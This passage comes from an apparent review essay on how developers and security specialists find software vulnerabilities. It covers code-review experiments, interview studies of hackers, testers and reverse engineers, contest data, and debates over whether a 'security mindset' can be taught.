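The puzzles fit on one screen and come with a specific question. Code review is closer to real work because reviewers see more code and have to decide for themselves what deserves a comment. In an early experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security problems in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more only because they were more willing to flag code as vulnerable.

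Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021). The instructions did not mention security. Each participant received one of two versions at random.

In the first version, the program inserted an employee's ID directly into a database query, which allows SQL injection. In the second, employees could buy extra days off, and the program calculated the cost by multiplying the number of days by a price. It never checked that the number was positive, so an employee who entered minus ten days would receive money.

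Both vulnerabilities arise because the program trusts what a user enters, and a simple check would remove either. Yet 52 of 80 reviewers (65 percent) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 (21 percent) found the missing check for negative numbers. Those who found the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. One called it "literally school example." There is no equally famous example of entering a negative number of holidays, so reviewers had to work out that attack themselves.

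This pattern fits the idea that skill transfers where two tasks share specific elements. Many developers seem to have learned what one particular attack looks like rather than a general rule such as "never trust input", which should have led them to find both vulnerabilities about equally often. The experiment can't prove this, because different people reviewed the two versions, but random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was much better than the other.

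Years of professional experience had no significant effect here either, but people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, as were those who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code. These are associations rather than proven causes, but they suggest that what developers regularly pay attention to matters more than how long they have been programming.

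### Is attention missing, or knowledge?

Someone who overlooks a vulnerability may have been thinking about other things, or may not know that the code is dangerous. Prompting people to think about security can help separate these causes. Those who then find the vulnerability had the necessary knowledge and lacked only attention, while those who still miss it lacked something else.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) applied this to code review. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website, which contained two vulnerabilities. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and password data to a log file, where other people might read them. It also hashed passwords with MD5, the outdated function that several freelancers in the password studies had chosen.

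Telling participants that the researchers were interested in security problems, rather than giving them no special instructions, raised the share who found the log-file problem from 3 to 46 percent and the share who noticed MD5 from 21 to 61 percent. Braz and colleagues estimate that their security instructions, with or without a checklist, increased the odds of finding a vulnerability eightfold. The exact factor is uncertain, especially for the log file, because only one of the 33 people without instructions found that problem. But the effect was large for both vulnerabilities, as it was in the password studies.

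The holiday experiment used a different kind of prompt. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative number.

The table combines the two experiments. For the first two vulnerabilities, the middle column is the difference between the prompted and unprompted groups. For the others, it is the share of people who found the vulnerability on the second look.

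| Vulnerability | Found without a prompt | Found only with a prompt | Missed even with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password data in a log file | 3% | 43% | 54% |
| Outdated hash function (MD5) | 21% | 40% | 39% |
| SQL injection | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Negative number of holidays | 21% | 11% | 68% |

The middle column, roughly the part that attention explains, is large for the log file and MD5 and smaller for the vulnerabilities in the holiday program. A second look could help even without a warning, which would inflate the last two figures. However, about half the participants had missed an ordinary bug in the holiday program the first time, and nobody reported it on the second look. Rereading alone therefore seems to have helped little, although people hunting for a vulnerability may have ignored other problems.

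Many participants said they had been thinking about something other than security. One reviewer who missed the log-file problem had been looking at the structure and readability of the code. Among those who found the SQL injection only after the warning, the most common explanation was that they had needed a reminder to focus on security. Developers describe their normal work in a similar way. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when they described what they look for in a review.

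The right-hand column is harder to interpret. Reviewers who missed the MD5 vulnerability mostly lacked knowledge. Someone who has never heard that MD5 is unsafe can read the name without seeing a problem, and prompted reviewers who missed it gave lack of knowledge or experience as their main reason. But every developer knows that multiplying a price by a negative number gives a negative result, so the 45 people who never found that vulnerability failed to imagine an employee typing in a negative number, which is a failure of attacker thinking. Eight of them mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so they had looked for a flaw without considering how someone might cheat.

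A general prompt therefore draws reviewers' attention back to security, but does not give them a specific question to ask about a particular line. Braz and colleagues found that adding a checklist of such questions brought no significant improvement over the simple instruction. They gave some participants a list of 22 security questions and others a list of just seven that all applied to the code. Both lists included items related to the two vulnerabilities. With either list, 46 percent of reviewers found the log-file problem, the same share as without one. Some people may have ticked the boxes without thinking. If not, the result suggests that those who missed the problem did not recognise it even when a question directed them towards it.

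### Knowing about a flaw without noticing it

Attention and knowledge are not entirely separate, because people can know about a type of vulnerability and still fail to connect it with the code in front of them. An earlier experiment, *It's the Psychology Stupid* (2014), shows how often this happens. Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly professional developers, six pieces of code with a different vulnerability in each. They gave no hint for the first two. For the next two, they asked whether the code could produce unexpected results. For the last two, they told participants that the code had a security flaw.

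The average score per vulnerability, out of a maximum of 2, was 0.31 without a hint, 0.90 with the question about unexpected results, and 1.10 with the explicit warning. Most of the gain came from the question, which didn't mention security. But the hints always came in the same order, so some of the improvement may reflect practice or growing suspicion. Even when participants knew there was a flaw, they earned only a little over half the available points.

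Afterwards, the researchers compared these answers with the vulnerabilities participants said they knew. Twenty-five of the 47 (53 percent) had missed at least one vulnerability they were familiar with. The most common case was a bank's login page that displayed one message if the username did not exist and another if only the password was wrong. An attacker can use the difference to learn which usernames exist, then guess passwords for those accounts. Many participants knew about password-guessing attacks but did not connect them to the slightly different error messages.

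Still, people who were familiar with more of the vulnerabilities scored higher, with a correlation of 0.4. People who had taken a security class also did somewhat better. Participants scored best on SQL injection and worst on a weakness in how Python verified a website's identity, which had first appeared in vulnerability databases in 2013. These results support Votipka and colleagues' suggestion to count the types of vulnerability a person has encountered. However, participants reported their own familiarity, and they did so just after seeing the examples.

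These experiments probably overstate how much prompts would help at work. Participants read the instruction minutes before a single review, whereas a developer who sees the same reminder every day may stop noticing it. Ivory and colleagues point out that the benefits of prompts are often short-lived. The detection rates also count only the vulnerabilities that the researchers planted. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will find more of these but also raise more false alarms, which take other people's time to investigate.

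The 2022 experiment also gives a more precise estimate of the effect of experience than the puzzles do. The researchers recorded professional experience in six steps, such as 3–5 years and 6–10 years. For the log-file problem, their statistical model implies an odds ratio of about 0.98 per step, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 1.4. Each step is therefore unlikely to double a reviewer's odds of success, as one might expect if programmers normally learned to recognise vulnerabilities through their work, but a modest benefit remains possible. The model also adjusts for security habits and Java experience, so its estimate leaves out any benefit that long careers bring through them.

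### Experienced reviewers in real projects

Reviewers' skill is harder to judge in real projects than in experiments, because they work on different changes instead of all reviewing the same code. Paul and colleagues (2021) found that reviewers with more reviewing experience missed more vulnerabilities. Taken at face value, this would mean that practice makes reviewers worse, for instance because they become overconfident or have too many reviews to do.

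But teams have good reason to send their most difficult changes to their most experienced reviewers. Suppose experienced reviewers catch 60 percent of the vulnerabilities in difficult changes and 90 percent in easy ones, while newer reviewers catch 50 and 80 percent. If difficult changes contain 80 percent of the vulnerabilities that experienced reviewers face but only 20 percent of those that newer reviewers face, the experienced reviewers will catch 66 percent overall and the newer ones 74 percent. Experience would then appear to reduce detection, even though experienced reviewers do better on both kinds of change.

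Researchers can adjust for a change's size or the number of files it affects, but they can't easily measure how subtle a vulnerability is. The experiments avoid this problem, and they don't support the idea that reviewing makes people worse. In the holiday experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability. The 2022 experiment showed no clear effect of reviewing frequency. The most likely explanation of the field result is therefore that experienced reviewers receive harder changes or more of them, but this is unproven.

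Reviewers seldom discuss security, even in projects where it matters greatly. Braz and colleagues cite a study by di Biase and colleagues, which found that only about 1 percent of review comments on the Chromium browser project concerned possible security flaws. But they also cite research by Thompson and Wagner on more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces the number of security bugs. A team can benefit from having several people look at its code even if each of them misses most vulnerabilities.

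AI coding tools make this skill more important, because developers who use them write less code and have to judge more of it. AI-generated code is hard to judge for the same reason as the date-setting function, since it usually works when the input is normal. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, developers who used Gemini still failed most of the security criteria, even though they had been prompted about security. If the prompt worked as it did in the review experiments, the remaining flaws probably had more to do with a lack of knowledge than a lack of attention. But the experiment measured only the finished programs, so it cannot rule out that some participants never read the generated code closely enough to notice anything.

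## How security specialists find vulnerabilities, and what builders bring to the task

A code reviewer usually gets a limited piece of code to check, while a security specialist often gets a whole program, sometimes without its source code, and has to decide which parts to examine. Finding vulnerabilities therefore takes practice in searching as well as the ability to recognise a flaw. Researchers have mostly studied this work by interviewing and observing people who do it for a living, so they know more about how specialists work than about how well a developer would do in their place.

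Votipka and colleagues (2018) made the most direct comparison of security specialists with other software professionals, interviewing 15 hackers and 10 testers. The hackers often worked for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The interviewers asked participants to describe each step of their work, what they wanted to find out at that step, which skills they used and how they had learned them. The study is also a chapter of Votipka's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (2020).

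### From a new program to a report

Testers and hackers described much the same six steps. The web shop from the first section, where customers could see strangers' invoices, can illustrate what each step requires.

Before examining a program, testers and hackers look up its earlier bug reports, recent changes and the libraries it uses. Developers can read a project's history and know that hurried changes cause bugs. Security experience helps people judge which of these facts matter, for instance that the program uses a library with a known vulnerability. Testers have an advantage over hackers at this stage because they can read internal documents and ask the developers questions.

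The specialist next works out what the parts of the program do and how data move between them, a step called program understanding. In the web shop, this includes learning that the invoice page uses a number to look up a record. Developers do the same when they take over someone else's code, so development experience probably helps most with this step.

The third step is to map the attack surface, all the points where an outsider can influence the program. Any developer would list the shop's login form. The invoice number in the web address is easier to miss because customers don't normally edit it. In a later study, a specialist examining a router's software noticed a function whose name showed that separate parts of the software exchanged messages. He concluded that anything able to send such messages could also reach that function. Many developers would have understood the name but had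 less reason to draw that conclusion.

During exploration, people try out inputs or follow data through the code to see what happens. Developers do something similar when debugging: they make a guess, change one thing and observe the result. But a developer who is debugging starts from a known failure, while a hacker may have only a vague suspicion and has to decide when to give up on it. Exploration also raises new questions about how the program works, so people go back and forth between these middle steps.

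Recognition means realising that some behaviour is a vulnerability. A crash is easy to notice, but a page that shows a user someone else's invoice looks like any other page. The code review experiments suggest that developers often fail to recognise vulnerabilities, especially those that don't resemble ones they know.

The final step is reporting the vulnerability to someone who can fix it. Developers should be good at this, since they know what a colleague needs to reproduce a fault. A survey of developers in Votipka's thesis gives some evidence for this. Those with more than 11 years of experience were about 11 percent more confident in communicating about security than those with 3 to 11 years.

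In the same survey, years of development experience was not in the statistical model of confidence in identifying and mitigating vulnerabilities. Confidence was instead related to contact with security. Developers who had never found a vulnerability scored about 18 percent lower than those who had, and developers who had never worked with a security expert scored about 19 percent lower than those who had. Confidence does not measure skill as well as a test would, but the survey suggests that long experience of development and experience of vulnerabilities have different effects.

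### Breadth of exposure

Testers and hackers described similar knowledge of the systems underlying the programs they examined. According to Votipka, the main difference was the variety of vulnerabilities they had encountered. A tester who works on one company's products mostly sees that company's mistakes, while a hacker who moves between programs sees many more kinds. Hackers also learn from vulnerabilities that other people find. All 15 hackers read reports about vulnerabilities in many different programs, but only one of the ten testers did.

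The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied firefighters, military officers and other professionals, and proposed that experts decide quickly by recognising similarities between the current situation and earlier ones. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people who look for vulnerabilities work the same way. If so, someone who has seen a hundred kinds of flaw can compare a new program with more examples than someone who has seen ten, even if both understand the program equally well.

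This kind of expertise would be patchy. Votipka points out that a person can know a lot about cryptography but little about web applications, and that even someone who knows a type of vulnerability can miss it in an unusual form. Since nobody has seen everything, an organisation benefits from having people with different backgrounds examine its software, which is one argument for bug bounties.

Learning about vulnerabilities in lectures may not be enough. Many teams in the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests left out defences that their course had covered, and Votipka concludes that people at least need to observe vulnerabilities in real programs. This is plausible, but the contests did not compare lectures with practical exposure.

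The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Experts do many things automatically and may not mention them. Two people can also use the same words for very different activities. "I try unexpected inputs" might mean leaving a field blank or spending a week on one obscure function. Some of the similarity between the groups may therefore come from how generally they described their work.

The small sample affects some findings more than others. The gap in learning from others' bug reports, 15 out of 15 against one out of ten, is far too large to be due to chance, and the interview script asked about this directly, so testers are unlikely to have forgotten to mention it. The finding that system knowledge was similar is less secure, because with only 25 people and no test of what they knew, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

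It is also unclear whether reading reports makes people better at finding vulnerabilities, since people who are good at it, and who earn money from it, have more reason to read reports. The study didn't give both groups the same program and count what they found. Its non-specialists were testers, whose job is already to look for faults, so developers might differ from hackers in more than exposure.

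### Does building a program help people break others like it?

Parker and colleagues analysed the 141 teams that attacked other teams' programs in the second phase of the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests. Of these, 115 had also built a qualifying program, meaning one that worked as required.

After the researchers adjusted for contest and team size, teams with a qualifying program found about four more security flaws than teams without one. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.13 to 7.92 (p = 0.045), so the true advantage could be anything from almost nothing to about eight flaws. Each additional team member was associated with 1.2 more flaws, so having a qualifying program was associated with about the same increase as having three more people.

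The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Parker and colleagues tried all combinations of the factors they had chosen and kept the model with the best balance of fit and simplicity. Testing a factor on the same data that led to its selection tends to make it look more significant than it is. However, the estimate had changed little from an earlier analysis of only the first two contests.

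Years of programming experience had a less certain effect. Each additional year of average experience raised a team's overall score for breaking by an estimated 88 points, with an interval from -2 to 177 (p = 0.057). That is slightly less than the 100 points a team earned for finding a security flaw; an ordinary bug earned 25. Ten more years of average experience would add about as much to the score as two additional team members.

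But the overall score included ordinary bugs, which dominated the scores in the first contest. When the researchers counted only security flaws, the best model no longer included coding experience. Experience, if it helps at all, may therefore help mostly with finding bugs unrelated to security. Having built a qualifying program was associated with finding more security flaws but had no significant effect on the overall score.

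Building a program may have helped teams because it familiarized them with that particular task. Everyone attacked programs that followed the specification they had just worked with. A team that had struggled to stop outsiders from reordering the entries in its log knew that other teams might have failed to do so. This benefit would be real but narrow, and might not help the team attack a different kind of program, such as a web shop.

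Another possibility is that good programmers are good at both tasks. Of the 26 teams without a qualifying program, 18 had tried to build one and failed, and only eight had not tried. The comparison is therefore mostly between teams that succeeded at building and teams that failed, not between people who build software and people who don't. Parker and colleagues note that if the 18 were less capable programmers, the result would suggest that programming ability is correlated with success at breaking. Programming skill could explain that correlation, but so could general intelligence or good teamwork.

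Motivation could produce the same result. Some teams may have failed to qualify because they had little time, which would also have limited their search for flaws. Participants from the online course could pass it with a minimum score, so effort probably varied a lot. The model did not include the hours teams spent.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some programmers to build the target program, some to build an unrelated program and some to build nothing, then having all of them attack the target. If the first group did better than the second, the likely reason would be familiarity with the target. If the second did better than the third, building software would have a broader benefit. The contest's teams chose whether to build, so its results are compatible with either explanation.

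The contests suggest that knowing what a program should protect mattered more than specialised tools. Thirty-four teams used advanced techniques such as fuzzing or automated code analysis but gained no significant advantage. Parker and colleagues explain that such tools tend to find generic faults like crashes, while most of the vulnerabilities in the contests came from incorrect designs or misused cryptography. In the database contest, the successful attacks were simple tests of unusual cases. Finding these cases requires a good understanding of the specification, which a builder already has.

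### Understanding a program without its source code

Hackers often don't have a program's source code, the code that its developers wrote. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program works from its compiled form, the machine instructions that a computer executes. Compilation removes the comments and usually many of the names that make source code readable. Specialists use reverse engineering to find vulnerabilities and to study malicious software.

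Votipka and colleagues asked 16 people with at least three years of experience to open a program they had recently reverse engineered and demonstrate what they had done. People are less likely to forget steps when they demonstrate their work, although a demonstration is still tidier than the original search. Participants began with an overview of the program, for example by listing the text and system functions it used, and then scanned the parts that looked promising. Once they had a specific question, they usually ran the program under controlled conditions to answer it and used the result to decide what to look at next.

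Much of this resembles how developers read unfamiliar code. Security specialists and developers both notice beacons, which are recognisable features such as a function's name or a typical sequence of operations. They use these to guess what the code does, then check the guess by reading further or running the program. Both also use debuggers, which pause a program and show the contents of its memory.

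Familiarity with ordinary code helps even when the original source is missing. One participant worked mainly with a decompiler, a tool that turns machine instructions back into something like source code but sometimes makes mistakes. He could often spot the mistakes because the output looked strange, and "in programming, no one does anything all that odd." Anyone who has written a lot of software has a similar sense of what normal code looks like.

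The reverse engineers differ from developers mainly in how they search a program. Developers seldom need an overview first, because they know from a bug report or feature request which part to work on. They can also consult documentation and colleagues. Earlier research found that developers struggle with code stripped of meaningful names, whereas the reverse engineers had learned to use other clues, such as the patterns a compiler leaves behind.

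Experience guided these specialists throughout. Fourteen of the 16 relied on it to decide where to look first. When they had no relevant experience, they used simple rules, such as starting with the largest function. They avoided close reading where they could, and the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines one by one. But all the participants were experienced, so the study can't show which of these habits separate experts from beginners.

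*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 experts with 39 novices. The researchers built a website that displayed two small compiled programs and blurred everything except the block of instructions under the participant's mouse pointer, so they could record what each person looked at and for how long. Participants had to work out what input would make each program print a success message. Together, the programs had 155 blocks, 94 of which mattered for the solution.

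| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Blocks that the median participant never looked at | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after a single look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Average number of visits to blocks, including repeats | 1,368 | 4,326 |

The experts could often rule out a whole branch of the program after reading its first few instructions, while novices read more of the code and kept returning to parts they had already seen. Mantovani and colleagues consider this ability to dismiss irrelevant code one of the essential differences between the groups.

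Judging by their own figures, however, skipping irrelevant code explains only a small part of the difference in speed. For the second program, the median times each group spent on each function add up to about 57 minutes for experts and 210 for novices, a gap of 153 minutes. Irrelevant functions account for only 13 of those minutes. Most of the gap came from functions that everyone had to understand, where novices took roughly three to five times as long. Skipping irrelevant code would presumably save more time in larger programs, which contain far more of it.

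The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers defined experts partly by speed. They counted anyone who finished in less than 172 minutes as an expert, which was the slowest time among participants who said they often or usually reverse engineered programs. A fairer comparison groups participants only by how often they said they did this. Those who never did took 301 minutes on average, those who sometimes did took 233, those who often did took 86, and the three who usually did took 40.

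Other data support a link between experience and performance. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) reports that Basque and colleagues studied 48 participants and divided each person's score by the time they took. This measure distinguished self-described experts from novices.

Even so, these results are weak evidence of how ordinary developers would do. The novices in the website experiment all had some training in reverse engineering. The programs contained no vulnerabilities, so the experiment measured how well people understood compiled code, not whether they would notice a flaw in it. Developers would already know some of the necessary material. For example, the second program stored its data in linked lists, which programming courses commonly teach. But developers would have to learn what a linked list looks like as machine instructions, and this slowed the novices considerably.

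### Security work outside the code

Many hackers rarely read code of any kind. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 penetration testers, hackers whom organisations hire to test their systems, usually for a few days or weeks. The testers said they seldom reviewed source code, because it takes too long for most clients' budgets. Reverse engineering was common only in some areas, such as testing industrial equipment that uses undocumented protocols.

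Testing web applications is the area closest to ordinary development. Interviewees spent most of their time there on access rights. They obtained accounts for different groups of users and checked whether one user could reach another's data, which is how a tester would find the flaw in the invoice page. If nobody had documented who was allowed to see what, the testers had to infer the rules from the program's behaviour. Existing tools helped little, because deciding whether a page belongs to a particular user requires understanding the application.

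Several interviewees said injection flaws that were common ten years earlier had become rare because modern web frameworks prevent them automatically. One said this had shifted the search towards business logic, the rules for what an application should let people do. Developers may know these rules better than anyone, but most participants in the code review experiment missed a flaw of this kind, in which the code didn't check for a negative number of holidays.

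Tests of a company's internal network require different knowledge. The tester assumes an attacker has already got in and examines how much further they could go. The main target is often Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers. Testers look for problems such as incorrect settings, excessive access rights and known vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed. A system administrator would probably be better prepared for this work than a programmer.

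The most elaborate assignments are red-team exercises, in which three or four people spend a month or more trying to reach a goal, such as a particular server, without being noticed. They may deceive employees as well as attack computers, and they study how the company normally works so that their activity blends in. People learn very little of this from writing software.

All 12 interviewees said that experience helped them decide where to look, and eight also mentioned intuition. When Happe and Cito asked where this intuition came from, interviewees named earlier tests, previous work for the same client or industry, and capture-the-flag contests, in which players practise on deliberately vulnerable systems. Some also credited having built similar software in former jobs as developers. One had programmed in C and C++ and said of testing other people's programs, "I find the errors that I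 made back then."

This remark describes a plausible way for development skill to transfer to hacking. A developer who has made a mistake, and later learned that it was a vulnerability, knows what it looks like and why someone would make it. Learning about the consequences is essential, because without it the developer would not recognise the same mistake as a vulnerability in somebody else's program.

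Intuition can also mislead testers. Many interviewees paid special attention to features such as file uploads, and to programs written in PHP, because they had often found vulnerabilities there. Happe and Cito point out that testers who always look in the same places will keep finding vulnerabilities there and may overlook many elsewhere. The testers' reports of what works therefore partly reflect what they have tried.

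The interviewees thought it useful to spend two or three years in other IT work, such as administration or programming, before entering security. They had an average of nine years of work experience, and most had studied computing. Their advice is the opinion of people who succeeded in the profession, and the study had no comparison group of hackers who had skipped those years.

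## Attacker thinking: what it is and whether it can be taught

Most reviewers in the holiday experiment never imagined an employee asking for minus ten days off. Security professionals often explain such failures by saying that they themselves see the world differently, with a "security mindset", another name for attacker thinking. If they are right that this is a distinct trait, people could build software for decades without acquiring it. But if the difference is only in what they know and look for, a developer could get the same results by studying security and adopting the same goal.

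### The claim that security people think differently

The best-known version of the claim comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), he recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card for the buyer's address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

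Schneier argues that this kind of thinking does not come naturally to engineers, because they concentrate on making things work while security people concentrate on how things can be made to fail. He has often wondered how much of the mindset is innate, and thinks it is far harder to teach than cryptography or software security. He offers examples for this view but no data.

Even so, Schneier wrote the essay partly to praise a course that tried to teach attacker thinking. Tadayoshi Kohno, a professor at the University of Washington, encouraged computer security students to post security reviews of everyday things on a blog. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and asked whether a thief could do the same. Schneier thought her analysis of the risk was debatable, but that the important step was noticing the weakness.

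Several readers replied that good engineers think about failure constantly. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered in the comments that engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security people consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. Rare failures matter more when somebody can cause them deliberately. Few customers of the web shop would mistype an invoice number in the address bar, so a developer concerned with reliability could reasonably ignore it, but an attacker will type the wrong number every time. Developers already practise part of the habit when they ask what could go wrong, but they may dismiss the cases an attacker would choose.

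### What people who say they have it describe

Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals about it. They gave candidates a minimal description taken from earlier literature and selected people who strongly identified with it. From the interviews they concluded that the mindset has three connected aspects:

- Monitoring means keeping watch for anything that might be a security problem.
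- Investigating means looking into an oddity until it turns out to be a flaw or to be harmless.
- Evaluating means judging how much a flaw matters in its wider context.

On the invoice page, monitoring means noticing the number in the address. Investigating means changing the number to see what happens. Evaluating means working out that the flaw is serious because anyone with an account could collect every customer's billing records. Schneier would count much of this last step as ordinary expertise, so even people who agree that the mindset exists disagree about what it includes.

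According to Schoenmakers and colleagues, the three aspects develop in different ways and have different consequences, which is a reason to doubt that people either have the whole mindset or lack it. Most interviewees spoke well of it, but they also described strains on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. Earlier writers on the mindset had not mentioned these problems, which could easily arise for someone who keeps finding faults in colleagues' work and can't stop checking for danger at home.

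The study included only people who believed they had the trait, so it can't show that the trait makes anyone better at finding vulnerabilities. Their accounts are still good evidence of what security professionals mean by the term. A developer might monitor for oddities just as closely without calling it a security mindset. Successful professionals may also credit a special way of thinking for results that come more from years of practice.

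For *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 computer science students, half of whom had taken a security course. They recruited the students without mentioning security. When asked for words they associated with computer security, two students could not think of any, and only 40 percent gave the most common word, "privacy". Some had never thought much about attackers and formed their opinions during the interview.

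The students with the clearest picture of an attacker had specific knowledge to draw on. A doctoral student in cryptography explained that the field treats any possible program as a potential attacker. Another student ran a server at home and had watched automated programs constantly trying to log in. This knowledge was enough to make them take attackers seriously, without an unusual way of thinking.

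### One mindset or several

Arne Padmos argued in 2018 that there is little evidence for a single security mindset and proposed several attitudes suited to different roles. On this view, a developer should learn the attitude that helps in building software instead of imitating a penetration tester.

The definitions in use support the suspicion that the term covers several things. Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, considered "the ability to think like a hacker" too vague to teach. They started from the psychologist Robert Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts, and arrived at three components: technical capability, an unconventional perspective and strategic reasoning. (They had malicious hackers in mind.)

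The paper illustrates technical capability, unconventional perspective and strategic reasoning with an intruder whom Clifford Stoll tracked in the 1980s. The intruder had the technical capability, knowing the Unix operating system as well as a professional administrator did. A text editor on the system had a mail feature that moved files into other users' directories. The intruder took an unconventional perspective and realised that the feature could also move a file into the system's own directory, where the computer would run it with full privileges. The editor's developers had probably never considered this, because nobody had a legitimate reason to send mail there. The intruder also used strategic reasoning, altering logs and installing hidden ways back in.

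Hamman and Hopkinson derived this definition from a theory and a few famous cases, not from measurements of hackers. The definition implies that attacker thinking consists of several abilities. In Sternberg's theory, a person can be strong in one of the three parts of intelligence and weak in another, so someone could be excellent at planning an attack and poor at discovering the flaw it depends on.

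*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, an essay written as a dialogue, classes imagining attacks and blocking them as "ordinary paranoia" and reserves the term "security mindset" for guarding against errors in one's own assumptions. A paranoid programmer hides the password file in a specially protected part of the disk, while one with the security mindset distrusts any such protection and stores only hashes of the passwords, as in the password experiments, to limit the damage if it fails. By this standard, much of what Schneier describes would not count as the security mindset, and a person could write safer code without imagining any particular attacker.

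### Should developers think like attackers?

Adam Shostack, who worked on software security at Microsoft, objects to telling developers to think like an attacker. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), he compares it to telling people to think like a professional chef. Most people have no idea how a chef plans a menu or gets a hundred dinners cooked in an hour, and most developers know as little about how attackers spend their days. He accepts that the skill may be teachable, but says that demanding it from people who have never learned it leaves them embarrassed and no better informed.

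*"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (Shostack, 2016) adds that even experts misjudge how other groups think. Shostack's example is President Obama's remark that tribal division in Libya had been greater than American analysts expected. Shostack still wants defenders to study what real attackers do, but he doesn't think they need to adopt attackers' point of view.

Adam Shostack would have developers start from the design of their own software, which they already know. *Threat Modeling (Adam Shostack)*, Systems Playbook's summary of his book, lists four questions for developers to ask: what they are building, what could go wrong with it, how they will respond, and whether their response was good enough. This kind of structured analysis is called threat modelling. In *Threat Modeling for Developers*, Shostack also recommends design choices that remove whole categories of problems,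 such as programming languages that prevent memory errors.

To help with the second question, developers can use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of harm: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the web shop, a developer would draw the customer's browser, the invoice page and the database, with arrows showing the data that pass between them. At the arrow that carries an invoice back to the browser, the developer would consider "information disclosure" and ask whether someone could receive an invoice that isn't theirs. The developer could find the missing check this way without knowing how hackers think.

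Microsoft had already tried the vaguer approach in 2002, when it held four-hour classes of 1,000 people to train about 8,500 Windows developers, program managers and testers to find and remove vulnerabilities. Lipner, a former Microsoft security manager, writes in *Software development teams* (2017) that the concrete parts mostly worked, such as tools that searched the code for flaws and warnings about particular dangerous functions.

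Microsoft's exercises in thinking like a hacker went badly. Teams drew a diagram of their component and were asked to think of threats that could lead to any of the STRIDE harms. This worked reasonably well if a team included someone with real security skills, but otherwise the vague guidance left people frustrated. Microsoft also showed test teams some examples of attacks and asked them to find new weaknesses. They found a few interesting bugs, but far too few to justify the effort.

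Lipner concludes that motivated engineers do well when they have specific guidance on what to look for. The episode is informative because so many competent programmers took part, but the account is one manager's recollection fifteen years later and gives no counts of what each exercise found. The failed exercise also used STRIDE, so a list of possible harms is evidently not specific enough on its own. More specific guidance does not always help more, since in the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, a checklist of security questions helped no more than a simple instruction to look for security problems.

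John Kelsey, who had worked as a security consultant, defended the advice in a comment on Shostack's 2008 post. He wrote that designers tend to like their systems and look for reasons why attacks are impossible. He often found major problems just by asking a designer, two or three times, why he couldn't do some forbidden thing. The designers usually had all the information they needed to find the attack themselves, but hadn't been looking for one.

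Kelsey and Shostack disagree less than they seem to. Kelsey's questions gave the designers a new goal and a simple procedure they could apply to a system they knew well. Shostack wants to build the same kind of question into a method that developers can follow without a consultant.

### Attempts to teach and measure it

Hamman and Hopkinson quote the computer scientist Fred Schneider as saying that nobody knows whether adversarial thinking is innate or can be taught. A year later, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017) reported an experiment on the strategic component of adversarial thinking in *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*. They tested students before and after two hours of instruction in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The students became significantly better at anticipating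 others' strategic actions.

For example, suppose a defender can guard only one of two servers, and an attacker who reaches an unguarded server gains 3 points from server A or 1 point from server B. If the defender always guards A, the attacker takes B. If the defender guards A with probability p and B the rest of the time, the attacker can expect 3(1 − p) points from attacking A and p points from attacking B. When p is 3/4, both equal 0.75, the lowest expected gain the defender can hold the attacker to.

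The calculation helps in deciding what to guard, but it starts with a complete list of the attacker's options. Schneider, in a passage that Hamman and Hopkinson also quote, points out that game theory specifies every player's possible actions, whereas in security much of the difficulty is identifying them. A student could solve the server problem and still not realise that editing a web address is a possible move. The experiment is therefore evidence that two hours can improve strategic reasoning. It did not test whether students found more vulnerabilities, and a statistically significant gain may be small. Part of the gain may also come from practice, as with any test taken twice.

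Hamman's textbook, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, describes strategic thinking as relatively easy to teach. That may well be right, but it does not contradict Schneier, who was talking about noticing weaknesses.

Other courses come closer to that skill, though they seldom measure it:

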